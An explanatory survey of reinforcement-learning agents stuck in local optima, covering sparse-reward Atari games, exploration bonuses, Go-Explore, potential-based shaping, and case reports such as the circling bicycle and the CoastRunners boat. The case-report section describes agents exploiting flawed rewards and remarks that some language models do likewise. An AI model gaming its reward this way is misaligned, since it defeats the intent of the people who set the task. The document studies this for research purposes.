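In the mountain car problem, a car sits in a valley with an engine too weak to drive straight up to the goal, so it has to reverse up the opposite slope to gain momentum. In *GEP-PG*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) studied the continuous version, in which the agent chooses a force $a$ between −1 and 1 at each step. The agent receives a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and loses $0.1a^2$ at each step. A car that stands still for the whole episode gets a total reward of 0, and one that uses full force for all 1,000 steps without reaching the goal gets −100.

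Until the car first reaches the goal, every reward it receives favours using less force, which makes it less likely to get there. Colas and colleagues conclude that a gradient-based learner succeeds only if it reaches the goal early enough for the reward there to outweigh this tendency to stop. *Stochastic Policy Gradient Ascent in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2018) also describes local maxima at policies that keep the car still, but its policy-gradient method solved the task after about 25,000 samples.

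Colas and colleagues tested DDPG, which uses a critic network to estimate the value of each action and an actor network to pick the action. DDPG failed on the mountain car. Their remedy first explores without using the reward. It runs some random policies and records what each one does, using a few features the experimenter chose. It then repeatedly picks a random outcome as a target, takes the stored policy that came closest to it, changes that policy slightly, and stores the result. On the mountain car these policies have only two adjustable numbers, so the search is small. DDPG then trains on all the recorded moves. The combined method did better than the best version of DDPG alone.

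DDPG can also get stuck when there is no penalty for using force. In *The problem with DDPG*, Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019) placed an agent on a line where any step to the left, however small, earns the reward and ends the episode. Steps to the right carry no penalty. With the usual exploration noise, DDPG succeeded in only 94% of 10,000 runs. Even when the agent took a random action in 10% of steps, which guarantees regular rewards, about 1% of runs failed.

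In the failed runs the actor always moved right, although its training data continued to include rewarded steps. Matheron and colleagues then let the optimal policy collect the data from step 20,000 onwards, but the stuck agents did not recover. DDPG changes the actor only according to how the critic's estimate varies around the actor's current action. Here the critic had correctly learned that slightly smaller and larger steps to the right were all worth zero, so its estimate was flat around the current action and the actor did not change. The problem has no low-reward region, so the agents failed only because they did not learn from rewards already in their data.

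All the runs that found the reward within the first 50 steps succeeded, compared with 87% of those that had not found it after 1,600. Finding it late hurts because the actor drifts to an extreme action by itself before any reward arrives, and the reward is then too far from that action to pull the actor back. This may be part of why the remedy on the mountain car worked, since it supplied successful episodes before DDPG's training began. Separating this effect from that of the penalty for using force would require running DDPG on the same mountain car without the penalty.

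Optimism also helps on the continuous mountain car, where Störck and colleagues improved SAC's results over ten runs by adding their optimistic baseline. They also cite a 2026 finding that modern algorithms still perform suboptimally on this problem, which dates from 1990.

### The deceptive maze

A maze can mislead an agent even with no penalty for effort. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The ordinary, objective-driven search selected the networks whose robots finished closest to the goal in a straight line. The harder of their mazes has dead ends near the goal, so a robot stuck in one scores better than a robot that has started along the longer route to the goal. The objective-driven search solved this maze in 3 of 40 runs.

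Novelty search ignores the goal. It scores each robot by how far its final position lies from those of other robots, past and present, so a robot that ends up in a familiar dead end scores poorly. It solved the same maze in 39 of 40 runs. Evolution compares scores and doesn't compute gradients, so the obstacle was the equivalent of a misleading gradient, and dropping the misleading score removed it. The experimenters helped by choosing final position as the measure of novelty. This reduced the search to covering a small flat area, and a search that keeps reaching new places in an enclosed maze will eventually reach the goal. Colas and colleagues note that their own exploration stage has a lot in common with novelty search, and it also depends on the experimenter's choice of features.

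Diaz-Bone and colleagues recreated the situation with a simulated four-legged robot that has eight controls. The robot gets a reward for moving towards the goal, which helps it learn to walk, but a wall blocks the direct path, so the same reward also leads to a local optimum. Their algorithm keeps this reward and trains two policies. One maximises the estimated reward, and the other maximises the estimated reward plus a bonus for reaching states whose value estimates are still uncertain. Only the second, exploring policy acts in the maze, and the first learns from its data. The algorithm earned a higher return than SAC and three exploration methods, and it reached the goal earlier in training. Because the exploring policy tries the detours, the reward-maximising policy doesn't have to pass through worse behaviour. It can change course once the estimated value of the way round the wall is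 higher.

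## Atari games with rare rewards

Learning agents fail at a few Atari 2600 games in much the same way as they fail at Deep Sea and the deceptive maze, which researchers built to make exploration hard. The Atari 2600 is a home console from the late 1970s, and its games were made to entertain people. Since 2013, researchers have run these games through a program called the Arcade Learning Environment. The agent sees the screen, presses buttons, and receives each change in the score as its reward.

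Researchers measure training in frames. A game runs at 60 frames per second and the agent usually chooses an action every fourth frame, so the common budget of 200 million frames is 50 million actions, or about 39 days of continuous play. Many researchers also use sticky actions, where each step has a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of the one it just chose. This stops agents from scoring well by memorising a sequence of button presses.

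*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) sorts Atari games by how well DQN's occasional random actions explore them. These actions are enough for most games but fail on seven with sparse rewards: Freeway, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Private Eye, Solaris and Venture.

### The first key and the first treasure

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player searches a pyramid of 24 rooms for keys and treasure. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), before scoring, the player must climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole, jump onto a raised platform, climb down another ladder, walk left and jump over an enemy, and climb one more ladder to a golden key.

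As on a long Deep Sea grid, a random player has to get all of this right in one attempt. Salimans and Chen (2018) report in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* that uniformly random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps.

Losing a life does not reduce the score, so every policy that fails to reach this key scores exactly 0. The reward landscape between the start and the key is therefore flat, like the mesas Minsky described, with no low-reward region to cross.

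In Pitfall, the player runs through 255 jungle scenes looking for treasures worth thousands of points each, and loses points for touching a rolling log or falling into a hole. A player who stands still keeps a score of 0. Until the agent finds a treasure, every reward it receives makes it less likely to move, as with the mountain car.

Many algorithms make this worse by clipping every reward to the range from −1 to 1, which lets the same settings work across games with very different scores. After clipping, the penalty for touching a log is as large as the reward for a treasure, so an agent that hits two logs before its first treasure ends up with a negative total.

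Private Eye, a detective game, also requires hundreds of actions before the first positive reward. An average human scores 69,571 on it, compared with 4,753 on Montezuma's Revenge and 6,464 on Pitfall.

### Near-zero scores

The 2015 version of DQN scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames. Bellemare and colleagues reran it with sticky actions, and it scored 0.02. A3C, a policy-gradient method closely related to A2C, scored 0.06 after the same amount of play. On Pitfall, DQN scored −84 and A3C scored −9. On Private Eye, DQN scored 70 and A3C scored 95.

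Unsampled reward alone doesn't quite explain these scores. At one reward per half a million steps, a random player would reach the key about a hundred times in 50 million actions. DQN doesn't play at random once its value estimates have settled, so it may have found the key less often. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) note in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that failing to leave the first room is "not necessarily a failure of exploration", since even a random agent leaves it every few million steps. In their runs, PPO with no exploration method averaged 2,497 points after 1.97 billion frames, about a year of play.

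So DQN probably failed partly because it did not learn from rewards it had reached. Bellemare and colleagues found direct signs of this. DQN normally updates the value of a step using its own estimate for the next step, so a reward is slow to affect the values of earlier steps. The researchers mixed the total reward the agent went on to collect into this update, so that a reward affected every earlier step at once. Without this change, their exploring agent still saw far more rooms than an ordinary one, but its value estimates worsened and its score quickly fell.

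### Paying for novelty

Bellemare and colleagues made the agent explore by changing its reward. In a small problem, a program can count how often the agent has visited each situation and add a bonus to the reward for rare ones. On Atari, almost every screen is new in some detail, so nearly every count would be zero. They instead calculated a "pseudo-count" from a model that estimates how probable each screen is, given the screens so far.

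Let $\rho$ be the probability the model gives a screen, and $\rho'$ the probability it gives the same screen after seeing it once more. If the model were simply counting, with $N$ visits to this screen out of $n$ in total, then

$$\rho = \frac{N}{n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{N+1}{n+1}$$

Solving these two equations for $N$ gives the pseudo-count:

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

Seeing a familiar screen again hardly changes the model, so the screen's pseudo-count $\hat N$ is high. If one extra viewing raises the probability the model assigns to a screen from 0.010 to 0.011, for example, the screen counts as visited about ten times. The agent receives a bonus of $0.05/\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}$, which is 0.5 for a new screen, 0.05 after one visit and 0.005 after a hundred.

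After 50 million frames, DQN with this bonus had visited 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge and averaged 2,461 points, while the same agent without it had visited two rooms. By 100 million frames, the average was 3,439, and one run consistently scored 6,600.

The result also depended on when an episode ended. A3C with the bonus averaged 1,127 points when an episode lasted until the game was over, but only 143 when every lost life ended the episode. On Pitfall, the bonus lowered A3C's score from −9 to −156. The bonus presumably kept the agent moving, so the agent incurred penalties and still found almost no treasure.

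Burda and colleagues used random network distillation as a simpler measure of novelty. One network, with fixed random weights, turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce that list from the screens the agent visits. Its error, which is small on familiar screens and large on new ones, is the bonus.

An alternative is to reward the agent for failing to predict the next screen, but an agent trained this way seeks out anything random, such as a television showing static. When Burda and colleagues tried this bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, the agent ended up stepping back and forth between two rooms, because sticky actions made it impossible to predict which side of the doorway it would land on. It averaged 400 points. Random network distillation avoids this source of error because the random network's output depends only on the screen.

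With a random network distillation bonus, PPO averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge after 1.97 billion frames, well above the average human. A larger run of 16 billion frames averaged 10,070. The bonus also raised PPO's score from 105 to 8,666 on Private Eye and from 0 to 1,859 on Venture. It made little difference on Solaris, and PPO found no treasure on Pitfall with or without it.

In a separate test on Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues withheld the game's score and trained the agent on the novelty bonus alone. The agent still found more than half of the rooms, and four of five runs reached a best score of 6,700. The agent has to pick up keys and open doors to see new places, so seeking novelty also earns it points.

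### Saving the keys

The end of the first level contains a low-reward region. The level has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but opening a door uses up the key, and the exit lies behind two doors in a row. To finish, the agent has to walk past two doors that are easier to find and would give it an immediate reward. An agent that has learned to open the nearest doors therefore scores lower if it starts saving keys, unless it also completes the rest of the route.

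Burda and colleagues found that their novelty bonus was too small to make up for the lost points, so the agent found the right strategy only occasionally, by chance. One run visited all 24 rooms and finished the level once, with a score of 17,500. Agents can therefore cross this region by chance without learning a policy that does so reliably.

### Do the bonuses help elsewhere?

Many papers tuned their bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, and each paired its bonus with a different learning algorithm. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) held the learning algorithm fixed and changed only the bonus. The bonuses gave no significant gain on Montezuma's Revenge or the other hard games, and on some easy games they did worse than the occasional random actions DQN uses to explore. In a 2020 follow-up, Taiga, Fedus and colleagues found that bonuses tuned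 on Montezuma's Revenge gave little gain on other games.

Part of the progress on Montezuma's Revenge came from better learning algorithms and more play, since the score rose from DQN's 0 to PPO's 2,497 without an exploration bonus. This is consistent with the gap that Burda and colleagues measured between PPO with and without a bonus, because they ran both for roughly ten times the usual amount of play.

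### Starting closer to the reward

Another group of methods keeps the game's reward and changes where episodes begin. In 2016, Hosu and Rebedea started episodes from points in human play. Salimans and Chen needed only one recorded human game to supply the starting points.

Their method, which later work calls the backward algorithm, first places the agent near the end of the recording. PPO trains the agent from there until it scores at least as well as the human did over the same stretch. The algorithm then moves the starting point a little earlier and repeats this until the agent plays from the beginning. At each stage the agent only has to learn a short new stretch by trial and error, because it already plays well from the previous starting point onwards.

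Agents on Deep Sea almost never learned in this order, because they rarely reached the later cells. The backward algorithm starts the agent in later states, much as the theorems of Mei and colleagues assume that training starts from every state. The agent learns only from the game's reward, and it never has to accept a lower return on the way to a higher one. But the method needs a human demonstration and a simulator that can start from any saved state.

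Burda and colleagues point out that the early work with demonstrations didn't use sticky actions, so its agents could benefit from the game being deterministic.

### Go-Explore

In *First return, then explore* (2020), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues replaced the human demonstration with an automatic search. They suspected that novelty bonuses fail for two reasons.

One exploration failure is detachment, in which an agent loses track of a promising area. Suppose an agent finds two unexplored corridors and explores the left one for a while. As its policy changes during learning, the agent may forget how to reach the right one. It has already used up the novelty bonus along the route to that corridor, so no bonus leads it back.

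The other is derailment, in which exploration stops the agent from getting back to a distant place it has already reached. If a route takes 200 correct actions and the agent acts at random 1% of the time, it completes the route without a random action only 13% of the time. With less randomness it would arrive more often but hardly explore once it got there.

Go-Explore avoids both with an archive, a growing list of the places the agent has reached and the sequence of actions that led to each. The algorithm repeats these steps:

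1. Pick a place from the archive, with a preference for places it has rarely explored from.
2. Return there directly by restoring the saved state of the simulator.
3. Take 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that the player keeps moving in one direction.
4. Add any new places to the archive, and replace the stored route to an old place if the new route scores higher or is shorter.

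The algorithm shrinks each screen to a small, coarse grey image and treats screens with identical images as the same place, or cell. It adjusts the coarseness during the search.

Restoring a saved state isn't enough to solve Montezuma's Revenge. *Go-Explore* (2019) notes that a standard tree search scores 0 on the game because there are too many states to search.

The search produces sequences of actions that work only if the game plays out in exactly the same way each time. A second stage therefore trains a network with the backward algorithm, using the best sequences from ten separate searches as demonstrations and adding sticky actions. For most games, this takes 30 billion frames in total, or about 16 years of play, not counting the frames that the simulator skips.

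The resulting agents beat the average human on all 11 games that Ecoffet and colleagues tested, including the seven sparse-reward games. They averaged 43,791 on Montezuma's Revenge and 6,954 on Pitfall. On Private Eye, four out of five runs reliably reached the highest possible score.

Scores rose much further when the researchers defined cells by hand, using the player's room and position and, in Montezuma's Revenge, the level and the keys held. The average score was 102,571 on Pitfall, close to the maximum of 112,000, and 1,731,645 on Montezuma's Revenge, above the human record of 1.2 million. The search in Montezuma's Revenge also favoured cells where the player held more keys, so the researchers had directly rewarded the strategy that Burda and colleagues' agents rarely found.

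Pitfall's penalties hardly affect Go-Explore's search, because the algorithm selects places to explore by how often it has visited them, not by score. They also don't prevent learning in the second stage, because when the starting point moves back to just before a hazard, the policy can already collect the treasure beyond it, and getting past the hazard leads immediately to reward. Ecoffet and colleagues also replaced reward clipping with a single scaling factor for each game, so a treasure kept its full value relative to a penalty.

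The best evidence for derailment comes from a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a shelf. PPO found no reward in a billion frames, and PPO with a count-based novelty bonus found none in two billion. In all 20 of the bonus runs examined, the agent grasped the object at some point, but in 18 of them the count for grasping was at least ten times lower than the count for merely touching it. The agents had discovered the grasp but couldn't reliably repeat it, even though it still earned one of the largest bonuses. Go-Explore succeeded in 99% of its runs.

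Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version of Go-Explore that never restores the simulator. It uses PPO to train a policy to follow a stored route, with an additional reward of 1 for each stage reached and 3 for the final one. If the policy gets stuck, the algorithm makes its actions more random until it progresses. With the hand-defined cells, this version averaged 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge after 12 billion frames and 20,093 on Pitfall after 10 billion.

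### Agent57

*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first agent to beat the average human on all 57 games of the standard set. Earlier algorithms had beaten the human score on 51 or 52 games but often learned nothing on the rest.

Poor exploration was only part of the reason agents did badly on these games. In Skiing, the player has to pass through gates on the way downhill, and each missed gate adds a five-second penalty. The game gives the reward only at the end, so the agent has to work out which of its many earlier actions caused a bad result.

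Agent57 trains 32 policies in one network. Policy $j$ maximises

$$r_{\text{game}} + \beta_j\, r_{\text{novelty}}$$

where $\beta_j$ runs from about zero, for a policy that pursues only the score, to higher values for policies that explore. Each policy also has its own discount factor, so some plan further ahead than others. The novelty reward combines two signals. One measures how new a situation is within the current episode and vanishes quickly. The other uses random network distillation to measure how new it is over the whole of training.

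At the start of each episode, a simple bandit algorithm chooses which policy will play, based on the policies' game scores in recent episodes. Early in training, it can favour policies that explore and look only a short way ahead, and later it can switch to policies that pursue the score. The agent stores all its experience in one shared memory, so policies that pursue the score can learn from places that exploring policies reached.

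Agent57 trained for 100 billion frames, about 53 years of play. It averaged 18,756 on Pitfall, 79,717 on Private Eye and 9,352 on Montezuma's Revenge. Its tests were easier than Go-Explore's because they didn't use sticky actions.

### What got the agents through

| Agent | What it changed | Frames | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall | Private Eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | – | – | 4,753 | 6,464 | 69,571 |
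| DQN | – | 200 million | 0.02 | −84 | 70 |
| A3C | – | 200 million | 0.06 | −9 | 95 |
| A3C with pseudo-counts | Reward | 200 million | 143 | −156 | 100 |
| PPO | – | 2 billion | 2,497 | 0 | 105 |
| PPO with random network distillation | Reward | 2 billion | 8,152 | −3 | 8,666 |
| Agent57 (no sticky actions) | Reward, and which policy collects the data | 100 billion | 9,352 | 18,756 | 79,717 |
| Go-Explore | Data and starting state, with a resettable simulator | 30 billion | 43,791 | 6,954 | 95,756 |
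| Go-Explore with hand-defined cells | The same | 20–25 billion | 1,731,645 | 102,571 | – |
| Go-Explore without simulator resets, hand-defined cells | Data and reward | 10–12 billion | 97,728 | 20,093 | – |

PPO was the only method in this table to make real progress on the game's score alone, and it did so only on Montezuma's Revenge. That progress did not require crossing a low-reward region, because an agent has no reward to lose on its way to the first key. Plain PPO eventually reached about half the human score on a game where DQN had scored nothing, which is evidence against the idea that sparse reward permanently stops reward-driven training.

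Pitfall offers better support for the claim that training can't cross a low-reward region, though penalties may not be what stopped plain PPO there. PPO ended at exactly 0 after two billion frames, as an agent would if it had learned to avoid penalties by hardly moving. But A3C with pseudo-counts lost many points and still found almost no treasure. Treasure, like the prize on a long Deep Sea grid, therefore seems too rare for these agents to find even when penalties don't deter them.

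The agents that got treasure in Pitfall had more than the game's reward to guide them. In Agent57, a novelty bonus rewarded the exploring policies for reaching unfamiliar states. Go-Explore's search ignored the penalties when choosing where to explore, and its second stage began each episode at a point where the game's reward already led in the right direction. Neither agent crossed a low-reward region by following the game's reward from the start, so both results support the weak version of the claim, which allows crossings with help.

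Methods for exploring these games gave the agent very different amounts of information. Human demonstrations contain the whole solution, and hand-defined cells specify which features of the game matter. A novelty bonus contains no information about the goal, and Agent57 used the same bonus settings on all 57 games.

### After 2020

Once agents had beaten the average human on every game, researchers tried to reduce the amount of play agents needed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) presents MEME, an agent that needs far less play than Agent57. On Bowling, where the average human scores about 160, MEME reached 262 after 200 million frames. Agent57 had scored 34 after a billion frames and 240 after 90 billion. The reduction was smaller on other games. On Alien, MEME had 83,683 points after a billion frames, a third of Agent57's final score.

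Montezuma's Revenge has also been used to study forgetting. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) uses PPO with random network distillation on the game to compare training from scratch with further training of an already trained agent, which can forget what it had learned.

The average human score is a low standard for these games. The human record on Montezuma's Revenge is about 250 times the average human score, and the only agents here that beat the record used hand-defined cells. The best Pitfall score in the table without such cells is Agent57's 18,756, which is about a sixth of the maximum and was achieved without sticky actions.

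## Case reports of agents trapped by shaped rewards

When an agent is unlikely to reach a sparse reward by chance, its designers often add shaped rewards, such as a small bonus for progress. Agents trained this way sometimes settle on strange behaviour, such as riding a bicycle in circles. Researchers tend to discuss these cases together, but the cases involve two different faults.

An agent may behave strangely because its reward is wrong or because it is stuck under a sound reward. In the first case, the strange behaviour earns more than the intended behaviour, so training has worked and the agent isn't stuck. In the second, the intended behaviour would earn more but the agent doesn't reach it, often because it has settled in a local optimum. We can tell the two cases apart by comparing what both behaviours earn under the reward the agent actually received. Only the second case is evidence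 about crossing low-reward regions.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent trained to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Randløv describes the balancing stage in a Danish magazine article, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (1998). The agent sensed the bicycle's lean and the angle of the handlebars, and chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift its weight. Its only reward was a penalty for falling over, and it fell about 500 times on average before it could balance for 1,000 seconds.

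Randløv and Alstrøm first rewarded their agent for riding its bicycle towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, according to a passage from their paper quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. On each lap it earned reward while approaching the goal and lost nothing while moving away. The reward was wrong, and Randløv and Alstrøm acknowledged that it favoured the circles.

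They report that they eventually solved the whole task. But Cook, in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, describes a reinforcement-learning bicycle, probably theirs, that needed 1,700 practice rides and still could not ride in a straight line.

### Potential-based shaping

The fault in the bicycle's reward suggests a general repair, which is to charge the agent for losing progress exactly what it earns for making progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a theorem and traced several well-known shaping "bugs" to rewards that broke the rule. The designer gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which could be higher for situations closer to the goal. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the extra reward

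$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final situation has a potential of zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the episode began. The extra reward therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other form of extra reward can make a worse policy the best one, unless the designer knows more about the task.

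Klassen's slides illustrate this with a bicycle on a row of four positions, with the goal just beyond the last. Each move between positions costs 1, the final move to the goal pays 100, and there is no discounting. A naive designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. The potential-based version uses potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions and 9 for the goal, so a move back costs an extra 3. Suppose the bicycle starts at the first position and makes some number of round trips, one step forward and one step back, before riding to the goal. Its returns are then:

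| Round trips first | No shaping | 3 per forward move | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| 1 | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| 10 | 77 | 116 | 86 |
| 500 | −903 | 606 | −894 |

Under the naive bonus, each round trip adds 1 to the return, so the agent maximizes its return by putting off the goal indefinitely. Potential-based shaping adds 9 to the return of every route that reaches the goal (it would add 0 if the goal's potential were 0), so riding straight to the goal remains best.

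The theorem does not guarantee that the agent will find the best policy. Shaping shifts every return by the same amount, so low-reward regions keep their depth and width, the exact policy gradient is unchanged, and every local optimum remains a local optimum.

Shaping can still help, because it changes when rewards arrive and so changes the agent's estimates. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization* proves that a value-learning agent makes the same updates from the same experience whether it receives the shaped reward or starts with its value estimates raised by $\Phi$. Giving unvisited situations a high potential is therefore a form of the optimism that let agents solve Deep Sea. If the potential equals the best achievable value of each situation, the agent only has to look one step ahead to choose the best action, but a designer who knew those values would already have solved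 the task.

A bad potential can waste exploration and slow learning, according to course slides from Brown University (2024). Good potentials don't always speed up learning much either. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested potential-based shaping on a simulated humanoid learning to run and found only marginal gains in learning speed, although the shaped terms were less sensitive to scaling.

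### The boat that never finished the race

The best-known case of a wrong reward comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. They trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, with the game's score as the reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but doesn't directly reward progress towards the finish.

The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets again and again, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players. OpenAI also states that this score was higher than a boat could get by completing the course normally. Finishing the race would therefore have meant giving up reward for good, and the agent had no better-paid intended behaviour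 to find. (The circling need not be the best possible policy. Some other loop might score still more.)

DeepMind (2020) classes the reward for hitting targets as a shaped reward that changed the best policy. According to OpenAI, however, the researchers added no shaping of their own and assumed that the score would reflect the aim of winning. Potential-based shaping would not have helped, because it preserves the policy that the original reward favours, which here was circling in a lagoon. Clark and Amodei suggested learning from human demonstrations, human feedback on the agent's episodes, or experience transferred from similar games, but their post reports no tests of these remedies. Some language models exploit flawed rewards in the same way.

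### The brick that the robot flipped

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm with DDPG to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each episode lasted 7.5 simulated seconds, or 150 steps. The agent learned nothing when only stacking was rewarded, so they added rewards for earlier stages. At each step, the agent earned 0.125 for having its fingers near the brick, 0.25 for holding it above the table, and 1.00 for having the bricks stacked.

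*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov et al., 2017) lists three failures that occurred during the design of its shaped rewards for stacking Lego bricks. In one, the agent flipped the brick instead of lifting it, because the program measured the brick's height from the wrong point. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, explains that the reward used the height of the brick's bottom face, which rises when the brick tips over. This made it the wrong reward for lifting. If the agent could also receive 1.00 for stacking at the time, which the paper doesn't specify, it was also stuck in a local optimum, since the reward for flipping was much smaller.

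Another agent picked up the brick but would not stack it, because it would lose the reward for holding the brick before it began to receive the reward for stacking. Holding the brick is a local optimum next to a low-reward region. Suppose that holding the brick earns 0.25 per step, a successful stack earns 1.00 per step from then on, and a failed attempt earns nothing. Trying to stack is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than one time in four. An agent early in training that succeeds one time in ten would average 0.1 per step by trying, so it would learn to keep holding the brick.

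In the remaining failure, the reaching and grasping rewards led the agent to a grip from which it could not stack. To learn a better grip, it would have had to give up one that already earned reward.

Popov and colleagues found two ways around these problems. The first was to add rewards between stages that rise smoothly as the fingers approach the brick and as the held brick approaches its destination. With rewards only for reaching, grasping and stacking, the agent learned to grasp but got no further. With the smooth rewards added, it learned the full task. The second was to start some episodes partway through the task. When episodes began at points along the path of an already trained agent, all ten runs learned to stack within a million steps from the stacking reward alone. Like the backward algorithm on Montezuma's Revenge, this lets the agent learn the last part of the task first.

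In the same experiments, one failure to learn could easily be blamed on the reward. When the brick began in the gripper, the agent only had to place it, and no shaped reward could distract it. DDPG still appeared to make no progress in a million steps when it updated its networks once per step. With 40 updates per step, the first successful policies appeared after about 200,000 steps. Popov and colleagues suspect that one update per step was too few to fit the networks well to the data already collected.

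### The cheetah on its back

Half-Cheetah, the simulated runner from the introduction, has a nearly ideal reward. According to Colas and colleagues, its reward at each step is its forward speed minus 0.1 times the squared size of its action, and the episode continues for 1,000 steps even if it falls. Running well earns more reward than any clumsy way of moving, so an agent that moves badly is stuck.

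Irpan shows a video of an agent that slides forward on its back. His "best guess" is that the agent first learned to fall forward because that earned more reward than standing still. It then discovered that one hard push turned the fall into a backflip, which earned slightly more. Once it reliably landed on its back, learning to wriggle forward from there was easier than learning to get up and run.

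*Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (2017) provides better evidence because it compares several exploration methods under the same reward. Agents trained with DDPG and the other exploration methods quickly learned to flip onto their backs and wriggle. Agents that explored by adding noise to the policy network's weights, rather than to its actions, did much the same at first but later stopped doing this and earned far higher returns. They did so without demonstrations or extra reward, and the noise itself contained no information about how to run.

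That result comes close to refuting the strong version of the claim, but the paper reports no returns for the policies between wriggling and running, so we can't tell whether a low-reward region separated them. DDPG also learns from stored experience, including that of noisy policies that performed badly, so the policy it is learning doesn't have to pass through those bad policies.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) describes agents getting stuck on other simulated robots. A swimming robot can settle on curling up and flailing, for a return of about 130, though TRPO, an algorithm closely related to PPO, averaged 214 on the same robot. On Hopper, a one-legged robot that earns a bonus for each step it stays up, DDPG learned merely to survive until the episode ended. It averaged 1,632, compared with 2,965 for TRPO. Hopper's failure is visible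 in its returns, but a swimmer's learning curve can look like successful training. Henderson and colleagues point to video replays to show that the robot hadn't learned to swim properly.

*The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) is a log of an automated search that repeatedly modifies a training program. On the Half-Cheetah, the search raised the return from 3,512 to 7,622. The largest late gain, from 6,242, came from making the agent's actions more random at the start and allowing a wider spread of actions, which fits the idea that agents settle too early. Many other changes left the return at around 1,700 to 1,900. The log doesn't describe how those cheetahs moved, so they may have been on their backs or running very slowly.

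### How often this happens

| Case | Behaviour | Would the intended behaviour earn more? | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Rides in circles | No | Wrong reward |
| Boat | Circles in a lagoon | No | Wrong reward |
| Brick, flipped | Tips the brick over | Not for lifting, but probably for stacking | Wrong reward, perhaps stuck as well |
| Brick, held | Never stacks it | Yes | Local optimum |
| Half-Cheetah | Wriggles on its back | Yes | Local optimum |
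| Swimmer | Curls up and flails | Yes | Local optimum |
| Hopper | Only stays up | Yes | Local optimum |

A single case report is enough to prove that a failure can occur, but not to estimate how often, because nobody knows how many agents trained on similar rewards without trouble. Irpan thinks wrong rewards are the exception and poor local optima are much more common, but this is an experienced engineer's judgement and he gives no count. He also warns that he usually cites papers for their negative examples and leaves out the positive ones.

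He says some of his stories are second-hand. In one, a colleague's agent learned to leave the room at once, because leaving ended the episode with a reward of 0 and staying mostly brought penalties. This could be an exploration failure or a badly designed reward, depending on whether a competent agent could have earned more than 0 by staying.

Some failures may never appear in case reports. Researchers may miss a local optimum if they look only at a rising learning curve, and they may attribute a run that fails completely to a bug or an unlucky random seed.

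In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues wrote eight simple tests for flaws in reward functions and applied them to published work on self-driving cars. They found flaws in nearly all the reward functions they checked. This gives a better idea of how common such flaws are than single case reports do, but because the tests only look for flawed rewards, the result is little evidence of how often agents get stuck under sound ones.

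## Measurements of reward surfaces and policy entropy

Researchers can change a network's weights and measure the return to test whether every small change to the policy would make it worse. A video of the policy, such as one of a robot wriggling on its back, can't show this. The average return at every possible setting of the weights forms a surface, and the goal of training is to climb it.

A network has thousands or millions of weights, so researchers can't map the whole reward surface and measure slices of it instead. They move the weights of a trained policy various distances along one or two directions and run many episodes at each point to estimate the reward. Random directions show the surface around the policy, while the policy gradient shows how reward changes in the direction training would take next. A straight line between two trained policies shows the surface between them.

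Random directions need rescaling. In many networks, multiplying the weights into a unit by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten leaves the output unchanged. A step of fixed length may therefore be large for one network and negligible for another that behaves identically. Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022), in *Cliff Diving*, used a correction from research on image classifiers:

$$d_{i,j} \leftarrow \frac{d_{i,j}}{\|d_{i,j}\|}\,\|\theta_{i,j}\|$$

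Here $\theta_{i,j}$ is the group of weights feeding unit $j$ of layer $i$, and $d_{i,j}$ is the matching part of the random direction. After scaling, each part of the direction has the same norm as the weights it changes.

### Estimated gradients

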